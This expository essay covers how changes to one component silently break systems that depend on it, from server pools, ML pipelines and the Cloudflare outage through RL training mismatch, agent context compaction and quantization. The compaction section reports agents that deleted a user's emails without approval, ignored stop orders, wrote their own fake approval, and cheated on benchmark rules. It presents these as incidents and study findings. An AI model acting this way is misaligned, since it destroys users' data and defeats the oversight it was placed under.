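If 100 services share a pool of servers and each service's demand varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 servers, total demand has a standard deviation of 100. A reserve of 300 servers above average demand then covers three standard deviations. With a correlation of only 0.1 between services, the standard deviation of total demand rises to about 330, and the same protection requires about 990 extra servers. If the pool still has only 300, its chance of running short at any given moment rises from about 0.1% to 18%, although no service uses more on average or varies more than before. With perfect correlation, the pool needs 3,000 extra servers, as many as if each service kept its own reserve.

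An owner can easily miss this risk, because demands may be independent on ordinary days and rise together only after a power cut or a faulty update. Records from ordinary days would then support a reserve of 300 servers. The owner also has to size the pool for events that could hit many services at once. Pooling also lets a shortage spread. Before, a service that ran out of its own 30 extra servers harmed only its own users, but when the pool runs out, all 100 services may slow down together.

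## Machine-learning pipelines in which an improvement makes the whole worse

Services that share a pool of servers harm one another only when the pool runs short, but retraining a machine-learning model can harm other models that use its output at any time, even if the new version is better. Engineers call this entanglement, meaning that a change to one model alters how well the others work. In some cases a model silently relies on slack, and in others it depends on something else, such as another model's mistakes. A team can protect slack by leaving it alone, but it will want to fix mistakes even when another model depends on them.

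### Entanglement

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on experience at Google to explain why learned systems are hard to maintain. One reason is entanglement, which the paper sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model that predicts clicks from several signals learns a weight for each signal that depends on the others, so if the values of one signal shift, the best weights for all of them may change.

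Training also fits a model to the flaws in its inputs. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees too high, and a model learns to forecast electricity demand from its readings. The forecasts are good because the model has learned to compensate for the error. When someone repairs the thermometer, the forecasts become less accurate until the model's owners retrain it.

*Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes the site's system for recommending related images and attributes over 40% of user engagement to it. If another team fixed a bug in the data about an image's category, recommendations could get worse, because the ranking model had learned from the flawed data. The engineers had to retrain the model and release it together with the corrected data, which they could do only if they knew about the fix. Adding a new source of images could also make the ranking worse,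 because the model had never trained on images from that source. Liu and colleagues don't say how large these losses were.

The Pinterest case fails the first of the four conditions, although it looks like silent reliance because the team fixing the data could easily overlook its effect on the ranking. The ranking model depended on the category data staying wrong in the same way, so no amount of spare capacity, redundancy or tolerance in that data would have helped.

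### Undeclared consumers and correction cascades

A team often writes its model's predictions to a shared file or log, where other teams can find them. Sculley and colleagues call anyone who builds on such predictions without telling the owner an undeclared consumer. The owner then can't tell whom a change will affect. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions or strict service agreements, because engineers under deadline pressure use whatever signal is easiest to get.

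One of their examples does meet all four conditions. A company introduces new product numbers and keeps the old ones for a while to ease the transition. Its model still uses the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, because every product has a new one. The old numbers were redundancy that looked like waste to the database's owners.

In a correction cascade, one team trains a small model to adjust another team's predictions. Suppose a model predicts delivery times well in cities, but its predictions for the countryside are 10 minutes too low. A rural team adds a second model that learns to add 10 minutes. When the first team then fixes its rural predictions, the combined system's predictions become 10 minutes too high. If a third team has built on the second model, the error passes to its model too. Sculley and colleagues warn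 of an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate harms the system.

The rural team depended on an error of a known size, so this isn't reliance on slack either. The team could repair the damage by retraining its correction, which would learn to add nothing. Sculley and colleagues suggest avoiding the cascade by giving the first model the information it needs to tell the two cases apart or by building a separate rural model.

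### Self-defeating improvements

Retraining everything downstream does not always solve the problem, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail*. They describe a machine-learning system as a graph in which each point is a model, each arrow carries one model's output to another, and the arrows never form a loop. Each model has its own training data and a fixed test that measures its error.

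An update is a self-defeating improvement if the updated model does at least as well as before on its own test, but some downstream model does worse on its test, even after retraining on the new inputs. Training all the models together might prevent this but is often impractical. A cloud provider may own one of them, some may need updates every few hours and others rarely, and one upstream model may serve thousands of others with conflicting requirements.

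Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts by comparing four models, from the best imaginable to the one the team has. The figures here are invented.

| Downstream model | Error before the update | Error after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, using anything in the raw data | 2% | 2% |
| Best possible, using the upstream model's output | 6% | 4% |
| Best of the kind the team uses | 8% | 9% |
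| The one the team trained | 10% | 12% |

The gap between the first two rows is the upstream error, which comes from what the upstream model loses or distorts. The next gap is the approximation error, which arises because the team chose a model too simple to make full use of its input. The last is the estimation error, which comes from limited data and imperfect training. The update cuts the upstream error from 4 points to 2, but the approximation error grows from 2 points to 5 and the estimation error from 2 to 3, so the final result is worse.

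Any of the three errors can grow when the upstream model improves. The upstream error grows if the model gets better at something the downstream model doesn't need and worse at something it does. For example, a model that separates cats from dogs may improve by treating all dogs alike, which makes it useless to a downstream model that has to tell breeds apart. The approximation error grows if the improved output forms a more complicated pattern. In one of Wu and colleagues' illustrations, the downstream model can only separate two groups of points with a straight line, and no straight line separates the more accurate points. In another, the estimation error grows because the better input requires a more complicated curve, which the downstream model could draw but has to learn from only six examples.

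### Errors that had cancelled

When a model receives input from two others, how useful one of them is depends on the other's mistakes. For example, if one estimate is always 2 metres too high and another is always 2 metres too low, their average is exactly right. Correcting only one of them puts the average off by 1 metre.

Retraining would solve that, because the downstream model could learn to ignore the estimate that is still wrong. The problem is harder when the correction destroys information. Suppose a bank uses a model to find card payments by business customers, and the model receives only two yes-or-no outputs from other models. The first detects whether a message is about a payment but misses bank transfers. The second detects whether the sender is a business. Four kinds of message are equally common.

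| Message | Payment? Old model | Payment? New model | Business? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business, card payment | yes | yes | yes |
| Business, bank transfer | no | yes | yes |
| Private customer, card payment | yes | yes | no |
| Private customer, no payment | no | no | no |

With the old payment model, two yeses always mean a card payment by a business, so the bank's model is right every time. The new payment model is right 100% of the time, up from 75%. But the old model's mistakes were the only sign of how the customer paid. Without them, business card payments and business transfers look identical to the bank's model, and retraining cannot raise its accuracy above 75%.

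Wu and colleagues call the loss in such cases upstream compatibility error. Their example has the same structure. Two models make mistakes that offset each other, and a third classifies every point correctly until somebody replaces one of the first two with a flawless version. Sculley and colleagues had already warned that groups of models often work well because their errors are unrelated, so improving one model can make the group worse if its remaining errors become more like the others'.

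Errors that cancel each other out can meet the second, third and fourth conditions, since they are easy to miss, the upstream owner can remove them, and removing them improves the owner's test results. They fail the first condition because an error is not a reserve. Two models with unrelated errors come closer to meeting it, because each is a partial backup for the other, and a team that makes the models more alike removes redundancy.

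### A test with driving data

Wu and colleagues tested their idea on a system like one a self-driving car might use. One model compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the pictures. The system calculates distances from the disparity, and two more models use those distances to find cars and pedestrians.

Distance is a constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes a much larger distance error for distant objects. If an object 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels, one at 50 metres shifts by only 8. Underestimating the shift by one pixel adds about a quarter of a metre to the nearer distance and about 7 metres to the farther one.

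The old disparity model was trained to minimize errors in distance, which gave distant points more weight. The new one was trained to minimize errors in disparity, the measure used to score both models, and its average error was lower (1.21 versus 1.28). Wu and colleagues then retrained two kinds of detector, P-RCNN and F-PTNET, on each model's output. The scores measure how well the detectors placed three-dimensional boxes around objects, and higher is better.

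| Detector | Old disparity model | New disparity model | Perfect disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, P-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, F-PTNET | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

The last column shows that these detectors would gain a great deal from perfect disparity estimates, but this improvement came only at short range. The average error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that, and most cars were fairly far away. The score for cars dropped by only about one point, and Wu and colleagues give a single score for each combination, so some of the drop may be chance.

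The seven-point drop for P-RCNN's pedestrians is harder to dismiss and more surprising, because the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included distant pedestrians whose shapes had become noisier. That noise may have made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model raised P-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and F-PTNET's from 44.10 to 46.14. P-RCNN still scored slightly below the 34.42 it had reached with the old disparity model and all the training data.

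The car result comes close to silent reliance. The old model was more accurate at long range than its score showed, the car detector needed that extra accuracy, and the disparity team could lose it while improving its average. The result only loosely fits the first condition, because the detector gets gradually worse instead of failing at some limit. If a carmaker had required a score of at least 39, the update would have crossed a definite limit. The fourth condition would not hold if the team reported its errors by distance, because it would then see the loss.

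### An image-captioning system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) measured what fixing each component of a photo-captioning system would achieve before anyone built the fix. The first component lists words for what it detects in the picture. A language model uses only these words to generate 500 likely captions, and a third component chooses the caption that best matches the picture. Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct each component's output for 1,000 images, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had people judge the captions.

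| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Objects in the word list | 69.1% |
| Activities in the word list | 57.1% |
| Objects and activities | 68.0% |
| The language model's captions | 59.3% |
| The final choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the result slightly worse. The difference was only seven images in 1,000, which could be chance, but correcting both activities and objects also did worse than correcting objects alone. A picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses on a keyboard shows how a correction can make a caption worse. The detector wrongly listed a computer and had low confidence in the glasses, and the caption was "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". After people removed the computer and marked the glasses as certain, the language model had to account for the glasses. It rated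 a bear in glasses as unlikely, so it added a person to wear them.

The language model had its own weakness, which the detector's uncertainty about the glasses had hidden. It wasn't relying on slack in the detector. The remedy is a better language model, and in Nushi and colleagues' test, correcting all three components produced the largest gain. Correcting the final choice helped more than correcting the detector, which the designers had expected to be the best place to start.

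*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) attributes such surprises to the lack of specifications. In a program that calculates taxes, each part's answer is either right or wrong for its input, so fixing one part should never make the total less correct, although it may expose bugs elsewhere. But no specification defines the right word list for a photograph, and a language model may learn to compensate for a detector's usual mistakes. Kästner and colleagues add that ordinary software often has weak or missing specifications too, so machine learning worsens an existing problem.

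### Updates that break expectations

A new version of a model can be more accurate on average but still fail on cases the old version got right. Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to the people who use a model. Its compatibility score is the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right.

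In one hypothetical example, a doctor uses a system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make wrong decisions about their care.

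To test the effect, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which players decide whether objects are defective with advice from an AI called Marvin. A player who accepts correct advice earns 4 cents, and one who accepts wrong advice loses 16. The player can also have the answer computed, with no gain or loss. Marvin is right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepts breaks even on average. To come out ahead, players must learn when Marvin is wrong, for example about blue squares. The true answers are random, so players can't learn to do the task themselves.

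Halfway through the 150 objects, an update raised the accuracy of Marvin, the AI adviser, to 85%. For one group of players, Marvin made no new mistakes and was now wrong only about small blue squares, and their scores improved. For another group, Marvin made new kinds of mistakes, and the players did worse than they would have without the update because they had to relearn when to trust it.

By a rough calculation, a player who knows exactly when the old Marvin is wrong earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the more accurate Marvin makes new errors on 5% of all objects, in cases where the player had learned to trust it. Until the player notices, the average falls to 2.2 cents, because accepting one wrong answer costs as much as accepting four right ones earns.

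Ordinary retraining does not prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained models for three high-stakes tasks on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets always produced better models, but compatibility scores, which measure the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score was for a model that predicted deaths in hospital, which got wrong 60% of the cases that its weaker predecessor had got right. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020) trained a simple credit-risk model twice on identical data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. On average, the second model failed on about one in 18 of the cases that the first had got right.

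Programs can rely on a model just as people do. In Srivastava and colleagues' hypothetical example, a finance department uses a text-recognition model to read receipts and keeps a list of fake company names such as "G00gle llc.", written with zeros. Engineers retrain the model on more varied text and its overall accuracy rises, but it now tends to read a zero as the letter o. The fake name becomes "Google llc.", which isn't on the list, and the fraudulent receipt goes through.

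The receipt and hospital examples both meet the four conditions. The old model was accurate enough in one area for someone to depend on it there, nobody had written this down, and the developer could give up that accuracy while the average improved. The players in Bansal and colleagues' game learned the result of every decision immediately, but a doctor may wait weeks to find out whether a patient returns, and an undetected fraud produces no feedback.

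### The Cloudflare outage

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large number of websites and uses a machine-learning model to judge whether each request comes from a bot. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database that supplied this model took down much of its network. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, gives the company's account:

1. The model used about 60 features, which are traits of a request. Every five minutes, a program queried a database for the list of features, wrote it to a file and sent the file to every machine in the network.
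2. The query asked for the columns of a table by the table's name but didn't specify which database to search. This worked because the program could see only one.
3. At 11:05 UTC, engineers started changing permissions so that users could also see the underlying storage tables. They wanted finer control over access. The query now returned duplicate rows.
4. The software that handles traffic accepted at most 200 features. It reserved memory for them in advance, partly for speed. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed because nobody had written code to handle that error.

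Visitors to Cloudflare's customers' sites saw error pages from about 11:20. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked by 17:06. Prince's figures are not quite consistent. He writes that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is 120, well under 200. Elsewhere he writes that the change more than doubled the rows, so "doubled" is probably imprecise.

The engineers had changed the database one part at a time, which is normally a sensible precaution, but here it made the fault harder to find. A query produced a bad file only when it reached an updated part, so the network repeatedly failed and recovered, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. The gradual change also did little to limit the damage, because each bad file went to the whole network within minutes.

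This is mainly a case of Hyrum's law, because the query depended on old permissions that nobody had promised to keep. Narrow permissions are not slack that the database could use up. The slack was in the gap between the 60 features in use and the limit of 200, which the traffic software's owners had set themselves. As with Ariane 5, a change in one place pushed a number past a limit somewhere else. Among other remedies, Cloudflare plans to check its own files as strictly as files from users, which would give the software some tolerance for bad input.

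### When training and inference engines disagree

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it write many answers, scoring them, and making the tokens (pieces of words) in the better answers more likely. Two programs usually share this work. An inference engine writes the answers as fast as it can, and a training engine calculates how to change the model's weights. The calculation assumes that both engines assign the same probability to each token.

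The training engine and the inference engine don't compute quite the same token probabilities, even with identical weights, because they add up the same numbers in different orders and the computer rounds after each addition. If it kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then another 4 would leave 1,000, while adding 8 at once would give 1,010. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learval via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training engine gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line. The average difference was small, but for a few tokens the two probabilities differed by a factor of nearly three.

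Researchers had already suspected that this mismatch makes training collapse, but collapses have many other possible causes. The 2026 experiments isolated the mismatch's effect by using VeXact, an inference engine that matches the training engine bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code and always adds numbers in the same order, which makes it somewhat slower. The experimenters trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with VeXact and with vLLM, a widely used fast engine.

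| Run | Training reward | Score on new competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before it declined | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after it declined | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then got worse, while the VeXact run continued to improve. Since only the engine differed, the mismatch was enough to cause the collapse. A smaller test suggests that the mismatch caused updates to change some token probabilities in the wrong direction. In checks after each of the first ten updates, 17.3% of tokens had moved the wrong way with vLLM, and none had with VeXact.

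The usual remedy is to weight each token by its probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the inference engine. A token with a probability of 10% in the first and 0.1% in the second gets a weight of 100. This is correct on average, but a few tokens with extreme weights can dominate an update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found much worse extremes in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through. Engineers therefore cap the weights or discard the answers with the worst mismatch. In the VeXact experiments, combining the two came close to the result of training without any mismatch.

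Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) think in *Beyond Precision* that rounding is only part of the explanation. In their runs, the mismatch and the noise in the updates grew together during training, but the mismatch stayed small when they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a tenth. Answers suddenly became about three times as long around step 100, well before the collapse near step 300. They proved that the error in the update is at most a constant times the square of the answer's length, so tripling the length multiplies this limit by nine.

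Repeatedly halving the learning rate, starting some time after answers lengthen, can keep training from collapsing. For a model whose answers lengthened at about step 110, halving it every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but halving it every 250 steps was too slow to prevent a collapse. Switching to a more precise number format didn't prevent the collapse either, and most of the tested weighting methods only delayed it.

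These results are compatible with the VeXact experiments, in which removing the mismatch prevented the collapse, so the collapse there depended on the mismatch. Smaller updates may keep the model away from states in which rounding differences grow. Zhang and colleagues had no run without mismatch, so they can't rule out that an exact engine would also have prevented the collapse in their runs.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate rounding differences from policy lag, which arises when the inference engine keeps using old weights while the trainer moves on. In their runs, rounding differences stayed about constant, while lag grew because each biased update increased the next lag. One correction matched ideal training when the inference engine used low-precision numbers, with 46.5% of test answers right,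 but reached only 12.2% when the engine used old weights, so a team has to know which kind of mismatch it has. The constant rounding differences seem to contradict the findings of Zhang and colleagues, whose engines always shared the latest weights. But Li and colleagues deliberately stopped after 40 steps, before any collapse, so they may not have seen the later growth.

The rounding mismatch fits the four conditions well. A person reading an answer doesn't care whether a token had a probability of 30% or 31%, so the makers of an inference engine see any finer precision as slack they can trade for speed. The training engine needed that precision, but measures of speed or answer quality wouldn't show its loss. The second condition no longer holds everywhere, because Yao and colleagues reported the mismatch in 2025, and teams that now track the gap between the two engines during training will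 see it widen.

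## Cost-saving changes to language models in service

Engineers keep looking for ways to save money on a language model after training ends. A company that runs a model pays for each token the model reads or writes, so it can save by shortening what the model reads, storing the model in fewer bits or having it write less. Coarser rounding in the inference engine also saves a little on every answer. The savings are immediate, but the damage is easy to miss because the model usually still writes fluent text.

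### How context compaction works

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. An AI agent is a program in which a model works through a long task by calling tools, such as a file editor or an email client. It can easily fill the window because every message and tool result joins the history that the model rereads at each step. When the window is nearly full, the software around the model performs context compaction, which means it has a model write a short summary of the history, then discards the history and continues from the summary.

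Much of a long history is waste, such as search results the agent has already used, but it may also contain the only copy of an instruction from the user. The people who design the compaction step mainly want the agent to be able to continue its task, which it can do without remembering "wait for my approval".

### The email agent

Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, lost emails this way in February 2026. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to her inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete but to do nothing until she approved. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she explained that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction and began deleting emails in bulk. She ordered it to stop from her phone, but it didn't, and she had to run to the computer that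 hosted it.

*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she had tested the agent for weeks. But the test inbox was too small to fill the context window, so the compaction problem would not have appeared however long she tested. The 90-day server trial, by contrast, had some chance of catching B's failover.

The case fits the four conditions for silent reliance fairly well. Yue's safety depended on the agent keeping the full history, the compaction step could discard that history, and an agent that carries on smoothly looks like a success. It is less clear whether the case meets the condition about records. OpenClaw's summarizing prompt has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences, so its designers had foreseen the general need to keep them, but nothing checked that a summary contained them.

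The explanation is Yue's own, and it leaves some questions unanswered. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, and might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, because those orders were new.

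### The inbox experiment

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with an inbox of 460 emails and an agent based on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The user asked the agent to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized it using OpenClaw's prompt. After that, a scripted user wrote only "Keep going" or similar and never approved a deletion.

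The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had left out the rule. Only 25 of the 100 sessions continued from a summary that contained the rule.

| Summary | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Contained the rule | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Left out the rule | 75 | 28 (37%) |

Losing the rule made a deletion much more likely, though in most sessions without it the agent still deleted nothing. Repeating the rule right after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In some of those 13, the agent wrote something that looked like approval and then acted on it. The deletion tool had no approval step of its own, so the wording in the agent's context was the only protection.

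The experiment used one model and one task. Its 100 sessions came from only 20 separate runs, because Wang and colleagues continued each run in five ways from the same summary. The 25 sessions that kept the rule therefore came from just five summaries, and the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat.

### How many instructions survive

To find out whether the inbox was a special case, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 rules of the kind users give, such as "use metric units" or "draft my emails but don't send them". They inserted each rule at the start of 50 long histories in each of three settings: chat, work with tools, and online research. Then they compacted the histories and checked whether each rule was still there.

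The summaries and other shortened histories kept an average of 17% of the rules across eight methods, but results varied widely. Two of the methods don't use a language model to write a summary, and they kept almost nothing. One of these keeps only the five most recent turns, so it was bound to lose a rule stated at the start of the history. Without these two methods, the average is about 23%. The table shows results for two of the summarizing models, each tested with a prompt from OpenClaw and one from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. GPT-5.4-mini worked on histories of 220,000 tokens and gpt-oss-120b on histories of 100,000.

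| Summarizer | Prompt | Tools | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic's | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenClaw's | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic's | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenClaw's | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

OpenClaw's prompt, which has a heading for constraints, did much better than Anthropic's on tool and research tasks but worse in chat. A developer who tested GPT-5.4-mini with OpenClaw's prompt only on research tasks would conclude that compaction was nearly harmless. The chat histories were the hardest, perhaps partly because Wang and colleagues joined many separate conversations on related topics to make them long enough.

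Rules survived better in short histories. Some summarizers kept about 90% of the rules from tool histories of 10,000 tokens. Summaries of 100,000-token histories are hardly longer than summaries of 10,000-token ones, so each part of a long history gets less space. Rules also survived better when they came late, close to the instruction to summarize. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the start of the tool histories, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. An instruction that a user gives at the outset and expects to hold throughout is therefore the most likely to be lost.

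Compaction isn't the only way to lose a rule. Wang and colleagues also gave gpt-oss-120b a choice between two actions, one of which obeyed the rule. In the tool setting, it chose correctly as follows:

| What the model had in its context | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 46% |
| Full history, rule at the start | 65% |
| Its own summary, with Anthropic's prompt | 59% |
| A summary of the history without the rule, rule added at the end | 98% |

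The model often failed to follow a rule that had last appeared 100,000 tokens earlier, even with the full history in context. Compaction reduced compliance by only another six or seven percentage points. The model followed the rule far more often when it was placed right after a short summary than when the history was left uncompacted.

### Storing the instructions separately

Wang and colleagues used this result to build an extractor. A small language model reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains an instruction that should last beyond the current request. If so, the software adds the instruction to a separate list, which it attaches to every later summary. The summarizer never rewrites this list, so it can't drop instructions from it.

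The list contained 94% of the rules in the tool setting, 95% in research and 90% in chat. The model then chose the action that obeyed the rule in 93% to 96% of cases. Processing the users' messages in a 100,000-token history took at most about 13 seconds. Adding a sentence about preserving every rule to the summarizing prompt was less effective. In chat, it raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another.

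Wang and colleagues wrote the short, clearly worded rules in this test. They also collected 126 constraints from people's real software requests, and no compaction method kept more than 28.6% of them. They report no extractor results for these constraints or for the inbox, so it isn't clear how well the extractor would have protected Yue's emails. Losing the text of a constraint doesn't always change what the agent does. After compaction, the model still chose the compliant action in 80% to 86% of the cases with real constraints, compared with at least 93% when the constraint was in its context.

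### Good scores and missing rules

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied stronger models on tasks that take hours. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning research, rebuild a program from a working copy and its manual, or train a small language model. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold, the number of tokens at which the software compacts the history, from 160,000 to 380,000. GPT-5.4's history was compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest.

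Scores barely changed for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex has a window of 400,000 tokens, and its score on the research task fell from about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above to 0.38 at 160,000. Its score on the programming task stayed about the same.

The effect of a cheaper compaction method also depended on the model. When the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as before on the research task, but GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.16, to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to less than half that. Deleting older reasoning before summarizing lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same 0.16 and didn't hurt the other two models. A team could therefore test either change on Claude Opus 4.6, find no loss, and then apply it to GPT-5.4 and make that model much worse at the task.

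The programming task had three rules against cheating: the agent mustn't copy the original program, mustn't use the internet, and must write its own version from scratch. The first summary was missing an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and by the tenth compaction the average was 1.93. The losses accumulate because each summary starts from the previous one, and nothing puts a missing rule back.

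| Model | Rules missing per summary | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The summarizing prompt explicitly listed constraints among the things to keep. The comparison between models is a little unfair, because models that compact more often have more late summaries, which contain fewer rules. But both GPT models had lost more than one rule on average by the first summary.

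In these runs, the agent began cheating before the first compaction, while it still had every rule in its context, so the data don't support the conclusion that agents cheat because they forget the rules. Salle and colleagues point out that cheating may even cause the rules to be lost, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it into a summary.

### Why benchmarks miss the loss

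Salle and colleagues think that benchmarks hide the damage from compaction because the goal is fixed from the start, no user interrupts, and the agent saves its work in files. If a summary omits how far the agent has got with a program, the agent can open the program and look. The files are a redundant copy of most of what the agent needs to continue, but none of them contains the rule against using the internet. The score measures the finished program, so compaction can remove the rule without lowering the score.

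Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints that real users had given before a compaction in 44 recorded coding sessions. The next summary preserved 81% of them, but the losses were very uneven.

| Kind of instruction | Share of them dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Users' instructions about how to work or what to avoid disappeared about six times as often as their descriptions of what they wanted. Wang and colleagues similarly found that rules about how the model should reach an answer were generally lost most often.

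Part of the gap between the 81% figure and Wang and colleagues' 17% comes from what the two studies counted. More than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions described the product itself, which any useful summary would mention. Wang and colleagues placed a single rule at the start of a long, unrelated history, and most of their summarizers were fairly small models. But the summaries in the real sessions kept nearly two thirds of even the most vulnerable kinds of instruction. The loss in everyday use of a good coding agent is probably much closer to Salle and colleagues' figures, and still large enough to matter for a rule such as "don't touch the customer database".

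Salle and colleagues measured what the summaries left out in these sessions, but not whether the agents then did anything wrong. The 19% loss figure depends on an AI judge's decisions about which constraints had survived, and an AI judge from another company put the loss at 24.5%. The benchmark results come from a handful of tasks with two runs per setting, all in the same agent software. The highest threshold was 380,000 tokens, so the experiments don't show how the models with million-token windows behave when those windows are nearly full, which is when most agent software compacts.

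### Quantization, pruning and cache compression

Compaction shortens the model's input. Engineers can also shrink the model itself, usually by quantization, which stores its weights at lower precision. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The 4-bit version fits on a cheaper machine and usually runs faster.

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software has to round every weight to one of them. If a group of weights lies between −0.75 and 0.75, the 16 values can be 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.23 becomes 0.25. If one weight in the group is 7.5, the 16 values must cover a range ten times as wide, so they are 1.0 apart. Weights of 0.23 and 0.02 then both become 0.5. One unusually large weight can therefore erase the differences between many small ones.

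Pruning removes individual weights or whole blocks, such as layers. Engineers choose the parts whose removal least harms average performance. This is a clear case of local optimization, because a part that matters only for rare requests has almost no effect on the average and so can be removed.

Cache compression saves memory while the model is running. To avoid repeating calculations, the model keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token it has read. This cache grows with the length of the text. Compression methods discard the results for tokens that seem unimportant, for example because the model has paid them little attention. Salle and colleagues contrast this with compaction, in which a model writes a shorter version of the text. It seems possible for cache compression to cause the same kind of loss as compaction, because an instruction that hasn't mattered for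 an hour may look unimportant just before it is needed, but their experiments didn't test this.

### What a stable average can hide

Teams often check a smaller model by comparing its average accuracy with the original's. Suppose the original answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The smaller version gets 40 of those 900 wrong but gets 40 of the other 100 right. Its accuracy is still 90%, although 80 answers have changed between right and wrong. Anyone who relied on the 40 answers that are now wrong is worse off, like the doctor in Bansal and colleagues' example of an updated hospital model.

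Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked for changes of this kind in three small models. They used 12,148 questions about people of different ages, religions and other groups. The text never gives enough information to answer, so the right answer is always "unknown", and one of the wrong answers fits a stereotype. They asked each question five times at each of five levels of precision. Then they counted the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotype but the quantized version chose it at least once.

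They also measured perplexity, a standard check of how well a model predicts ordinary text, for which lower is better.

| Model | Rise in perplexity, 4 bits | Newly biased questions, 4 bits | Rise in perplexity, 3 bits | Newly biased questions, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 2.2% | 27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 5.6% | 10.2% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10.5% | 3.4% | 83.3% | 21.1% |

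Perplexity reveals the harm to the models at 3 bits but is misleading at 4 bits. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B had the smallest rise in perplexity of the three models but the largest share of questions whose answers became biased, so a team choosing between them by perplexity would pick the one whose answers had worsened most.

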